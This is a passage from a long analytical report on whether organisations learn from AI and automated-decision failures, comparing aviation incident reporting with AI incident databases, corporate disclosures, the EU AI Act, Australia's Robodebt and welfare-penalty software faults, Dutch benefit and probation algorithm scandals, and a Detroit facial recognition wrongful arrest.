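Four features of aviation make this research possible. The NTSB investigates accidents whether or not the airline wants it to, and publishes an account of the causes. Accidents are also hard to hide. The Federal Aviation Administration introduced computerised surveillance of less serious events in 1984, and the number of recorded incidents rose substantially. NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, so people can describe their own mistakes with less fear of the consequences.

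Aviation also has few operators. Twelve large airlines accounted for 531 of the 1,346 events that Haunschild and Sullivan studied, so a regulator could know each airline well. Finally, the number of flights is known, which can reverse a conclusion. The 12 large airlines had more events than the 174 medium-sized regional airlines, which had 371, but far fewer per 100,000 departures (1.18 compared with 8.78).

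Aviation inspired the AI Incident Database and is often cited as proof that shared records prevent repeat failures. Airlines also have a strong incentive to prevent them, because a crash kills an airline's own crew and customers, destroys an expensive aircraft and makes headlines around the world. In the incentive formula, d, the share of harms that an organisation pays for, is close to one for airlines. A benefits agency that wrongly stops a payment faces no comparable consequences, so it might keep repeating harms even with records as good as aviation's.

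### Hospitals

Hospitals borrowed incident reporting from aviation, and the results have been disappointing. Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in both fields, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care had focused on collecting large numbers of reports, whereas airlines used reports as a prompt to investigate and fix problems. Richards and colleagues cite Macrae's article for the related point that a collection of incident reports usually reflects people's reporting habits more than what happened.

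A report that a patient received the wrong dose doesn't show why it happened. To find out, somebody has to talk to the staff, look at the packaging and compare the case with others, which takes far longer than filling in the form. If reports arrive faster than people can investigate them, each additional one adds to the backlog and nobody learns from it. A high number of reports can be a good sign, because staff who trust their managers report more.

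Staff also leave many problems unreported, as Tucker and Edmondson's nurses did, so even a system with too many reports to review may lack the most useful ones. Organisations that use AI and ask caseworkers or doctors to report its errors are likely to have both problems.

### What companies say after an AI failure

The AI Incident Database has no investigators. In 2023 its editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers, in the hope that companies would explain their own failures. Richards and colleagues found that by March 2025 the editors had tagged 163 of the database's 4,743 reports as responses, covering 48 of its 962 incidents.

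Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements that a developer or deployer had made on its own initiative. (The paper gives the total as 64 in one place, but 163 matches its finding that 97% did not meet the database's definition of a response.) Some of the others were comments that journalists or regulators had extracted, and these often blamed someone else. For instance, when *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher blamed the outside company that had supplied them. Many of the rest recorded reactions from victims, parents or legislators.

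The five official statements included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch, and a report from the operator of a security robot that collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. Google also acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images. In each statement, the company said it intended to learn, but not what it had learned or would do differently.

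Richards and colleagues found that responses were less common when it was obvious who was responsible. One organisation had both developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them involving deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of incidents with responses. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a school in New Jersey, the editors tagged 21 responses, as parents organised, police investigated and politicians proposed new laws. When government bodies harmed members of the public, by contrast, the researchers found only one response, from Detroit's police after wrongful arrests.

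A developer's response may also depend on who was harmed. Microsoft answered the Tay affair with a blog post, but when one of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened an investigation within a month. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the incentive theory would predict this difference, because an organisation is better placed than an individual user to hold a developer accountable.

A company that says nothing about a failure may still have learned from it and kept the fix quiet for fear of a lawsuit. A quiet fix can stop that product from failing the same way again, but it doesn't help another company avoid the same mistake in its own product.

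### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must describe their important risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they can be liable for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these filings with incidents from three public databases. They used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings that a company involved had made both before and after the event.

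In half of the 1,901 cases, the companies did not disclose the type of risk involved, either beforehand or in their next filing. Alphabet's filings, for example, did not cover the type of harm involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, though they did cover the type involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die.

Companies seem to learn little about their risks from incidents. Of the 1,049 incidents whose type of risk had not been disclosed, only 99, or 9%, led companies to add that risk to their next filing. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents, and revised the text to mention the technology, product or harm involved in only 1% of cases. The share of incidents missing from the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies began to disclose many kinds of AI risk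 at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests a general change in what investors expected to read more than a response to particular failures.

Deployers disclosed less than developers. Companies had already disclosed the type of risk in 58% of incidents where they supplied the system and 24% of those where they only used it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. A deployer may also regard an AI failure as its supplier's problem and so have little reason to look for the risk in its own operations.

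This evidence shows only what companies tell investors, and a company could repair a system without mentioning it in a filing. The matching was also loose, because a vague sentence about the right type of risk counted as disclosure. More importantly for police forces and benefit agencies, public bodies don't file with the SEC, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents the researchers collected involved no company registered there.

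Disclosure may still be useful. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Those operators had to disclose events that had already happened, whereas most AI filings describe events that might happen.

### What AI incident databases cannot show

Because the databases rely mainly on the press, they miss people such as the wrongly rejected job applicant who never learns that software was involved and so can't tell a reporter. They also don't record how often AI systems are used. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, but without the number of miles driven, that figure can't show whether the cars were becoming safer or how they compared with others. Greater use of AI or more press interest could also produce a surge in recorded incidents. CSET's *Key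 Takeaways From “The Mechanisms of AI Harm”*, a summary from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, takes the surge as a sign that current efforts at prevention are falling short. They may be, but the surge alone doesn't establish that.

The lack of investigation is harder to make up for. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children and AI. Two people independently judged what had gone wrong in each, and on a sample of 150 their agreement on the type of failure scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0.8 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions. Haunschild and Sullivan's coders scored 0.87 when they classified causes from the NTSB's reports. The two scores use different formulas and categories, but a professional investigation plausibly makes causes easier to agree on than a newspaper article does.

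Jiao and colleagues also recorded one main failure for each incident. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded this as a reliability failure, but noted that nobody had confirmed the alert before the police responded. Anyone who searched the codes would learn that the detector was inaccurate, but not that the procedure allowed its mistake to lead to an armed response. Airlines seemed to gain most from events with several different causes, so a record with room for only one may lose the most useful information.

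People can learn more from AI failures when somebody investigates them. Richards and colleagues describe Macrae's study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural. The study was possible because the crash was a transport accident, so public bodies had investigated it and published their findings.

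The databases also have no agreed way to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues, who reviewed AI incident governance in July 2026, leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model that many organisations use. Suppose a face recognition product contributes to eight wrongful arrests by five police forces. An editor who records one incident for the product will find no repeats. One who records an incident for each force will find four, and one who records an incident for each arrest will find seven. Airlines largely avoid this problem because each crash is clearly a separate event.

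Editors currently decide by hand which incident a new report belongs to. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that ranks existing incidents by how closely their descriptions resemble the new report. This should help editors group articles about the same event. Finding different events with the same cause is harder, because their descriptions may have little in common.

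AI also has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Automated monitoring can't fully replace one. In a study they cite of cloud services that run generative AI, people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of the incidents. Those incidents were technical faults, in a service where engineers know what normal operation looks like. Automated monitors are even less likely to detect that a system has refused a benefit to someone entitled to it.

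### Serious-incident reporting under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act could supply some of what the databases lack, because it makes reporting and investigation compulsory. It applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many uses in policing, public benefits, hiring and health care. The duty arises when such a system directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

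- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Most of the duty falls on the provider, the Act's term for a developer that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must report to the national market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The deadline is two days after it learns of a serious disruption to infrastructure, 10 days after it learns of a death and 15 days in most other cases. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the inquiry.

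Article 26 gives the deployer a smaller role. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the reporting duty. Police forces and other law enforcement bodies do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

This division makes sense for a faulty product, because the provider can correct it for every customer. It works less well when the harm comes from how the deployer uses the system. The deployer then has to recognise that its own practice has breached someone's rights and volunteer this to its supplier and a regulator. The person affected may be the only one who knows that anything went wrong.

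Some of the failures described so far would also fall outside the rules, even if they had happened in the EU. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, which probably describes Robodebt and the travel-data match. Near misses don't count either, so an agency that caught errors in a pilot, as HMRC did, would not have to report them.

Reports go to the authorities, and Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the Act does not require companies to publish them. An agency planning a new system would therefore hear of another agency's failure only if a regulator or the provider passed it on. Sidhu and colleagues add that the European Commission's reporting template covers what went wrong, the likely cause and the effect on users, but not the effect on other groups. For a benefits system, that leaves out the effect on the claimants who are harmed, because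 the users are caseworkers.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing, benefits and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so the postponement would also delay the first compulsory reports.

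## Benefits agencies: what official inquiries found

An official inquiry can provide the investigation that AI incident databases lack, because it can demand an agency's files and question its staff. Australia and the Netherlands both held major inquiries into agencies that had wrongly demanded money from benefit claimants. Public bodies in both countries later had further failures, so the two cases test whether a thorough public account of one harm is enough to prevent another.

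### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover benefit overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the department's tax data covered a whole year. The department therefore divided each person's annual income equally across 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging.

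Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in half a year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job, claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports no income. Averaging the year's income gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 (these rates are invented). The correct payment is A$600, but an income of A$1,000 would reduce it to A$200. The software calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, a false debt of A$5,200 in total.

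Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but not for casual and seasonal workers, who are also among the people most likely to move on and off benefits. The department had used averaging before Robodebt. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, the main legal objection was to using a yearly average as the only proof of what someone earned in a given fortnight. Recipients who disputed a debt had to show that they did not owe it, which sometimes meant accounting for work they had done years earlier.

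The New Daily (2023) puts the amount wrongly recovered at more than A$750 million, from 381,000 people.

### Who knew that Robodebt was unlawful

Government lawyers identified the legal problem before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, heard of the plan in October 2014 and asked for legal advice. In November it learned that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ. The Royal Commission later found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time.

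The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, concluded that Robodebt was more than a failure of communication between two departments. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes her finding that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, knew that the proposal for the scheme was misleading "but chose to stay silent". Holmes also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and described officials going to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings.

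Warnings continued after the launch. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected income averaging, and several oversight bodies held inquiries, but the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department complied with the rulings in individual cases and did not appeal, so the cases never reached the level at which the tribunal publishes its reasons. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told the Department of Social Services in a draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department did not have the advice finalised.

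The tribunal cases resemble the nurses' workarounds. Cancelling one person's debt solved that person's problem but also removed the dispute that might have forced the department to change the method. The nurses worked around problems because they had no time to do more, whereas the commission found that some senior officials wanted the legal question to stay unanswered.

*Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports that Jeannie-Marie Blake, a compliance officer who worked on the scheme, is suing the Commonwealth. Blake alleges that she too objected to averaging, in about mid-2016, because casual workers earn different amounts each fortnight. She alleges that her team leader told her to carry on, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service. She also alleges that managers began checking more of her work after she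 gave evidence to the Royal Commission in January 2023. No court had tested these allegations when Neilson reported them in July 2026. If they are true, people in the department knew about the problem with averaging, and managers discouraged staff from acting on it.

The government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone in November 2019, five years after the first legal advice and in the same month that the Federal Court ruled against the scheme.

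### Settlements and recommendations

In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. Only about A$112 million was compensation, which would be less than A$300 each if divided equally among 381,000 people. In September 2025, after the commission had revealed what officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a second legal action. Inquiries can therefore increase the amount a government pays for a harm, as well as explain how it happened. In this case taxpayers paid the extra amount, about a decade after the decisions that caused the harm.

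The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a new legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The commission also wanted agencies to make their business rules and algorithms available so that independent experts could examine them, according to Information Age, a magazine for computing professionals. The government accepted the recommendations for a legal framework and a monitoring body, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*.

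In 2026, three years after Holmes reported, the main reform aimed at preventing another Robodebt had been accepted but was not yet law. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that year that the Attorney-General would lead work on federal rules.

### A second failure in Australian benefits

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises unemployed people who miss appointments, job searches or other compulsory tasks. Private employment service companies record most of the failures. Repeated failures lead to a "penalty zone", where a person can lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then the benefit itself. Anyone whose benefit is cancelled must wait four weeks and apply again.

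The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the framework. Services Australia, which ran Robodebt under its former name, the Department of Human Services, applies the most serious penalties.

Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the benefit of anyone who had persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. For example, a person who missed a morning appointment but turned up in the afternoon might not deserve one. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse.

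This went on until July 2024 and affected 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces the error to what people in the two agencies assumed about one another. DEWR's policy team thought its lawyers knew that the system cancelled payments automatically. The lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording required. Both believed that the amendment only brought the law into line with existing practice. Services Australia asked about the change from "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". The agencies met four days later. DEWR repeated that no process would change, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

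The agencies' quality checks could not find the error because they relied on the same assumption, that the approved process was lawful. Staff checked only whether officials had followed it. This closely fits Argyris's description of quality control as single-loop learning. A reviewer could have examined all 964 files and found each correct by the agency's standards without discovering that the process itself was unlawful.

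DEWR seems not to have known about the problem until September 2023, when outside lawyers advising it on another matter pointed it out. Holmes had published her report only two months earlier. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepts that the position in September 2023 was uncertain, but concludes that DEWR knew enough by March to stop. In the Ombudsman's view, DEWR passed the risk to job seekers.

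The Royal Commission into Robodebt helped to delay a safeguard. In 2022 Parliament told the head of DEWR to set up a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules on fairness, transparency and bias in digital employment services. DEWR drafted one but postponed it after the commission, so that it would match the government's wider work on automated decisions. That work was a response to the commission. The Ombudsman points out that DEWR could have adopted its rules and revised them later.

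### Was it a repeat?

In both cases, software took money from people without the individual judgement that the law required, and officials let it continue after lawyers had raised doubts. But the Royal Commission found concealment in Robodebt, whereas the Ombudsman describes mistaken assumptions followed by a lack of urgency in the other case. The two failures also differed greatly in scale, and DEWR itself eventually reported the problem to the Ombudsman.

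Officials may have become quicker to act, judging by their response to another fault in the same framework. The law gives a person whose payment is on hold four weeks to restart it after being told how. The software used the wrong dates to calculate the four weeks and did not send notifications as intended. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* dates the fault to December 2020 and says staff discovered it in September 2024, while changing the system. DEWR paused cancellations under the four-week rule on 24 September.

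| Failure | Fault began | Warning or discovery | Officials stopped it | Delay after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's income averaging | 2015–16 | November 2014 | November 2019 | 5 years |
| Cancellations for persistent failures | April 2022 | September 2023 | July 2024 | Almost 10 months |
| Cancellations after a missed deadline to reconnect | December 2020 | September 2024 | 24 September 2024 | Under a month |

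Three cases are too few to show a trend, and by the third DEWR had already stopped one set of cancellations and was looking for problems. Faster reactions would also not fix the delay in noticing faults. The table shows that the second fault lasted about 17 months, and the third nearly four years, before anyone with the power to act noticed, even though the people losing money knew at once that their payments had stopped. After the September pause, the system still cancelled 45 more payments automatically.

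The third fault may be the largest. Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group of community legal centres, estimates from its own analysis that agencies illegally cancelled about 310,000 people's payments. DEWR has not published its own total, but accepts that anyone who lost a payment under this rule between December 2020 and December 2025 may be eligible for compensation.

### Compensation that put the burden on claimants

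Like Robodebt, DEWR's first attempt to put things right placed a burden of proof on claimants. It reviewed the 964 cases and offered compensation only where it judged that an official applying the correct law would not have penalised the person. Anyone else had to send in more information, in some cases more than three years after the event, and DEWR's first letter did not say when the wrongful cancellation had happened. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) criticises DEWR for making claimants prove the effects of the agency's own mistake.

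By December 2025, DEWR and Services Australia had paid A$872,963.80 to 604 people. The average payment of about A$1,445 is roughly four weeks' benefit, so most people probably got back the money they had lost and received little for missed rent or distress. L in the incentive formula was therefore close to the value of the withheld payment, which gave the agencies only a weak reason to check the software.

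The losses also fell unevenly. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but an average of 16% of people using the employment service. A quarter of all those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty reading. People in these groups may find it hardest to challenge a decision, which makes an error less likely to be discovered.

### Why Australia resumed the penalties

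On 26 October 2026 DEWR restarted two of the paused measures. It can again cancel payments when people miss the four-week deadline and suspend payments when they refuse suitable work. The type of cancellation involved in the 964 cases remains on hold, and DEWR expects to resume it in early 2027.

DEWR bases its case on its duty to apply the law Parliament has passed. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's head, Duggan, wrote that no measure would resume until he was satisfied that the software and the decisions complied with the law. DEWR says it has corrected the dates in the system and rewritten its notifications, which now explain what people must do, by when, and how to ask for a review. For the penalties still on hold, the government has promised that humans will take part in key decisions and use discretion where the law requires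 it.

Welfare groups had urged the government not to resume the penalties. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), five organisations on DEWR's own advisory group jointly objected that DEWR had not shown how its new process would prevent unlawful decisions, and that people calling to contest a penalty routinely waited more than three hours. The Digital Protections Framework, which Parliament had asked for more than four years earlier, was still not in place when the penalties resumed. DEWR had consulted on a draft in September 2026 and was considering the responses.

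The five groups also want the government to abolish the framework, because they believe that withholding money from poor people does harm even when it is lawful. DEWR is correcting errors within a policy that its critics reject, so testing could not satisfy them completely. Their objections about lawfulness are easier to settle, because an independent reviewer could check the dates and notices in a random sample of the new cancellations and publish the error rate.

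Earlier technical reviews give the critics some grounds for caution. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte found DEWR's system increasingly unstable and could not vouch for its decisions. DEWR published the review as *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Deloitte later had to reissue it to correct faulty citations and its summary of *Amato*, the court case that ended Robodebt. In the new version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used generative AI. Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings, and the Ombudsman had reached similar conclusions by a different method.

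The pause also did not stop employment service companies from issuing suspension notices. The number of notices rose from 504,000 to 618,000 in one quarter while the Ombudsman was investigating, according to DEWR figures cited by the Antipoverty Centre. A notice does not always lead to a lost payment, but any faults in how companies decide to issue notices could still affect people while cancellations were on hold.

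### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and may later have to show that they were entitled to it. For years the tax authority treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare fee, as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority also labelled many parents fraudsters and refused them ordinary repayment plans. From 2013 it chose which applications officials should check using a risk model in which lacking Dutch nationality was a risk factor.

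The model affected who came under suspicion, but the punishment was severe because the authority read the law strictly, and the courts upheld that reading for years. The authority would still have ruined families over minor errors if the model had been unbiased, though they would have been different families. A milder repayment rule would have led to far fewer ruinous debts, even if a biased model had still caused unfair checks.

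As in Australia, someone inside the agency had already pointed out the problem. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser, wrote that the agency had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

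### What happened when agencies checked themselves

The Dutch parliament then tried to make the whole government learn from the scandal. In Motion 21, it demanded that every ministry and executive agency check whether its own systems used birthplace, nationality or other indicators of origin unnecessarily. This was an unusually direct attempt to prevent the same harm from recurring across a sector, whereas Australia's reforms mostly depended on new laws.

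Erasmus Magazine's *DUO must re-examine the processing of personal data* reports that auditors found the review by DUO, the student finance agency, "too limited to determine whether the review was conducted properly" and warned that it might have missed relevant processes. DUO was also supposed to judge whether its uses of personal data were proportionate, but did not because it found this too complex. It had narrowed the review because it was short of staff, and the education ministry learned of this only when DUO handed in its findings. The minister, Eppo Bruins, supported a call for DUO to repeat the review.

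Even a complete search for data on origin might have missed the worst problem at DUO. In separate fraud checks, the agency looked for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. It chose whom to investigate partly by type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. None of these criteria directly recorded origin, but together they singled out students with a migration background more often than other students. The government apologised for this indirect discrimination and decided to cancel all the related penalties and repayment demands.

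The tax authority's data had included a field for nationality, so in Motion 21 parliament asked agencies to look for similar fields. That search was aimed at a repeat of the last failure, but to find indirect discrimination, an agency has to compare how often it investigates different groups and how often it finds fraud in each. That requires data on people's origins, which agencies may be reluctant to hold if they are anxious to avoid another scandal.

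### Probation algorithms and fraud profiling

A later review, by inspectors from outside the organisation, found more problems at the Dutch probation service, Reclassering Nederland. The service used algorithms in about 44,000 cases a year to estimate whether someone would reoffend, and judges used the resulting reports to decide on sentences and early release. In February 2026 justice ministry inspectors reported that the system was wrong in 20% of cases, according to Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). Since 2018 the service had applied the formula for suspects to convicted people, and vice versa. One algorithm, OxRec, also handled drug use incorrectly, left out serious psychological problems and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. The service stopped using the algorithms.

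Researchers had warned the justice ministry in 2020 that OxRec's use of postcodes could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling. The service's director, Jessica Westerik, said it had taken the warning very seriously and had concluded that there was enough scientific evidence for using neighbourhood and income. The swapped formulas were a separate and more basic mistake, and in most cases the errors made people look less dangerous than they were.

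The service had reason to examine OxRec closely in 2020, although the criticism it received did not identify the faults that inspectors later confirmed. It appears to have answered that criticism without checking whether the software was using the right formula. The swap had existed for about two years by then, and a test on a few cases with known answers could have revealed it.

In May 2026, more than five years after the childcare inquiry, a commission warned of the risk of discrimination in data-driven fraud profiling and urged a halt, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). The Netherlands was still debating whether public bodies should use such profiling at all.

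### Similar failures without AI

The Dutch incapacity benefit errors, in which no risk model chose the victims, help show how much these harms depend on automation. The Employee Insurance Agency, UWV, decides whether people are too ill or disabled to work and how much they should receive. Doctors and employment specialists assess each claimant, and staff calculate earlier wages and enter them into ageing computer systems.

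The Netherlands Court of Audit nevertheless found large-scale errors between 2020 and 2024. Miscalculated daily wages left at least 16,385 people underpaid and at least 12,000 overpaid. Together, these equal about one in eight of the 220,000 new claims. Those underpaid lost an average of €2,745 before tax over the period, and some lost about €25,000. The auditors also estimated that UWV had wrongly refused 400 people and wrongly accepted 1,600 because of a different error in calculating income.

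UWV's internal quality reports contained worrying signs, but its staff did not realise that they were making more mistakes. The pandemic had reduced quality checks and support from colleagues. UWV and its minister were concentrating on shortening the waiting list and assumed that most payments were correct. Claimants could hardly check the calculations themselves. UWV gave the ministry plenty of information but was reluctant to point out risks because the two did not trust each other.

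Most of these causes also appear in the automated cases. Officials pursued a target that did not account for the harm, the people affected could not see how the agency had reached its decision, and nobody acted on reports that showed errors. A ban on algorithms would not have prevented any of that. UWV's errors persisted for about as long as Robodebt did.

Automation still matters because it produces a different kind of error. UWV's staff made various mistakes in different files, so the agency has to search for them, and it has enough staff to check only 43,000 of the 220,000 cases. Robodebt applied one wrong method to everybody. Such an error can quickly affect hundreds of thousands of people, but once someone admits to it, the agency can find the victims with a query. Automation also removes people who might object. The Royal Commission considered the removal of the human element a key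 factor in the harm Robodebt did.

### Michigan and later American cases

The American state of Michigan had already tried something close to Robodebt. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that compared claims with employers' records and could decide without human review that a person had committed fraud. It spread the income an employer had reported for three months evenly over the weeks, just as Robodebt would later spread a year's income over fortnights. People who did not answer a questionnaire in time could face penalties of four times the disputed amount. The agency later reviewed more than 22,000 decisions the software had made alone and found 93% of them wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

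Michigan stopped letting its MiDAS software make decisions alone in 2015, while Australia was preparing Robodebt. Nothing in the Royal Commission's main findings suggests that Australian officials knew about MiDAS, and they had clear legal advice of their own. Better international records might have given critics another argument, but the officials who kept quiet about the legal advice would probably have done the same with evidence from Michigan.

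The United States has since had related failures. At the end of 2020 California stopped unemployment payments on 1.1 million claims that a contractor's software had marked as suspicious. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office later reported that about 600,000 were legitimate. California was facing a wave of organised fraud, and doing nothing would also have been costly. But the state stopped paying people before establishing that their claims were false, as HMRC later did with Child Benefit. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Tennessee had unlawfully ended people's public health insurance, partly because of programming and data errors in an automated eligibility system. The Tennessee case is less similar, because it concerned faulty records more than suspicion of fraud.

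### How far inquiries can be trusted

The Robodebt commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints part of the commission's findings. Press reports alone could not have shown that a department received unfavourable legal advice in November 2014. Weaker inquiries can also miss such evidence. The commission found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of Robodebt.

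Hindsight affects even a thorough inquiry. Investigators know which warning turned out to be right and look for it in the files, but officials at the time saw it among many others, some of them mistaken. This does little to excuse Robodebt, where officials hid explicit advice. It is a better excuse for DEWR in the autumn of 2023, when its lawyers had raised a doubt but it had no settled answer. The Ombudsman's decision to criticise the delay mainly from March 2024 allows for this.

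Inquiries also tend to find many causes without being able to establish which mattered most. The Court of Audit lists at least five reasons why UWV's errors persisted. Any one of them might have been enough, or all five might have been necessary. To find out, an inquiry would have to compare UWV with an agency that differed only in its quality checks, and there is no such agency.

The choice of cases is a bigger obstacle to judging how often agencies learn. Suppose 100 agencies read about Robodebt while planning similar schemes. Eighty drop or redesign their plans, 20 go ahead, and five of those 20 cause a scandal. The public record will then include the five scandals but almost nothing about the 80 agencies that changed course. Amsterdam's decision to abandon a welfare-fraud model after a pilot is a rare example of a change of course that was publicly documented.

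Scandals also make people search harder, so some failures that seem new are old ones that had gone unnoticed. The Dutch inspectors examined the probation algorithms as part of a wider study prompted by the childcare and student finance scandals, and outside lawyers noticed DEWR's error soon after the Royal Commission reported. But the swapped probation formulas dated from 2018, before the childcare inquiry, and both Australian software faults began before Holmes was appointed.

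A fairer test would follow every agency that was planning or running a similar scheme when Robodebt collapsed. Researchers could then check whether agencies that changed their plans later made fewer wrongful decisions per claim than those that kept theirs.

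## Policing: what arrest records and court files show

Detroit's police provide a count of how often they used a system before and after they changed the rules for it, which the benefits cases lacked. Police forces also use software to predict where crime will happen, but facial recognition is easier to trace because a wrongful arrest produces a warrant and a charge, and sometimes a lawsuit in which officers explain under oath how they chose the suspect.

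### How a search becomes a wrongful arrest

In October 2018 a thief stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police later arrested Robert Williams, who had been driving home from work at the time of the theft. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, represented him. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false facial recognition match. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives his side's detailed account of the investigation. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that the police later called the investigation "shoddy".

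The case began with poor footage from the shop's camera, which showed the thief in bad light, wearing a hat and never facing the lens. Facial recognition software turns a face into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of stored photographs, so it works less well when shadow, angle or clothing hides detail.

The software then produced a list of possible matches. These lists usually rank people by how closely they resemble the picture, so the top name is only the closest resemblance in the database. If the culprit's photo isn't in it, the search can still return the people who look most like him.

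An examiner for the Michigan State Police, which ran the search, then picked Williams out of hundreds of photos. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes her later testimony that she "loved" the pattern of his facial hair and the thickness of his lips. She had matched the thief to Williams's expired driving licence, but the search had not matched him to Williams's current one, which should have made the identification less convincing.

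A detective then put Williams's current licence photo in a lineup with five others. The witness was a security contractor who had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the same video. She knew that facial recognition had produced the lead. She compared the six photos with a still from the video and picked Williams.

Finally, the detective asked for an arrest warrant. He mentioned the facial recognition match, but according to the complaint he didn't say that the picture was poor, that the licence had expired or that the witness had never seen the thief in person. In other cases officers have left out the search altogether and told the court only that they had identified the suspect. A judge who doesn't know about a search can't ask how good the picture was. The person arrested may not find out either, which makes it harder for them to hold anyone responsible. When the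 Post published its investigation in January 2025, only seven states explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose such searches.

### Why the lineup is not independent evidence

Detectives use a lineup to check a suspicion against a separate source, the witness's memory. The check works only if the witness is unlikely to pick an innocent suspect, and software that searches for lookalikes makes that mistake much more likely.

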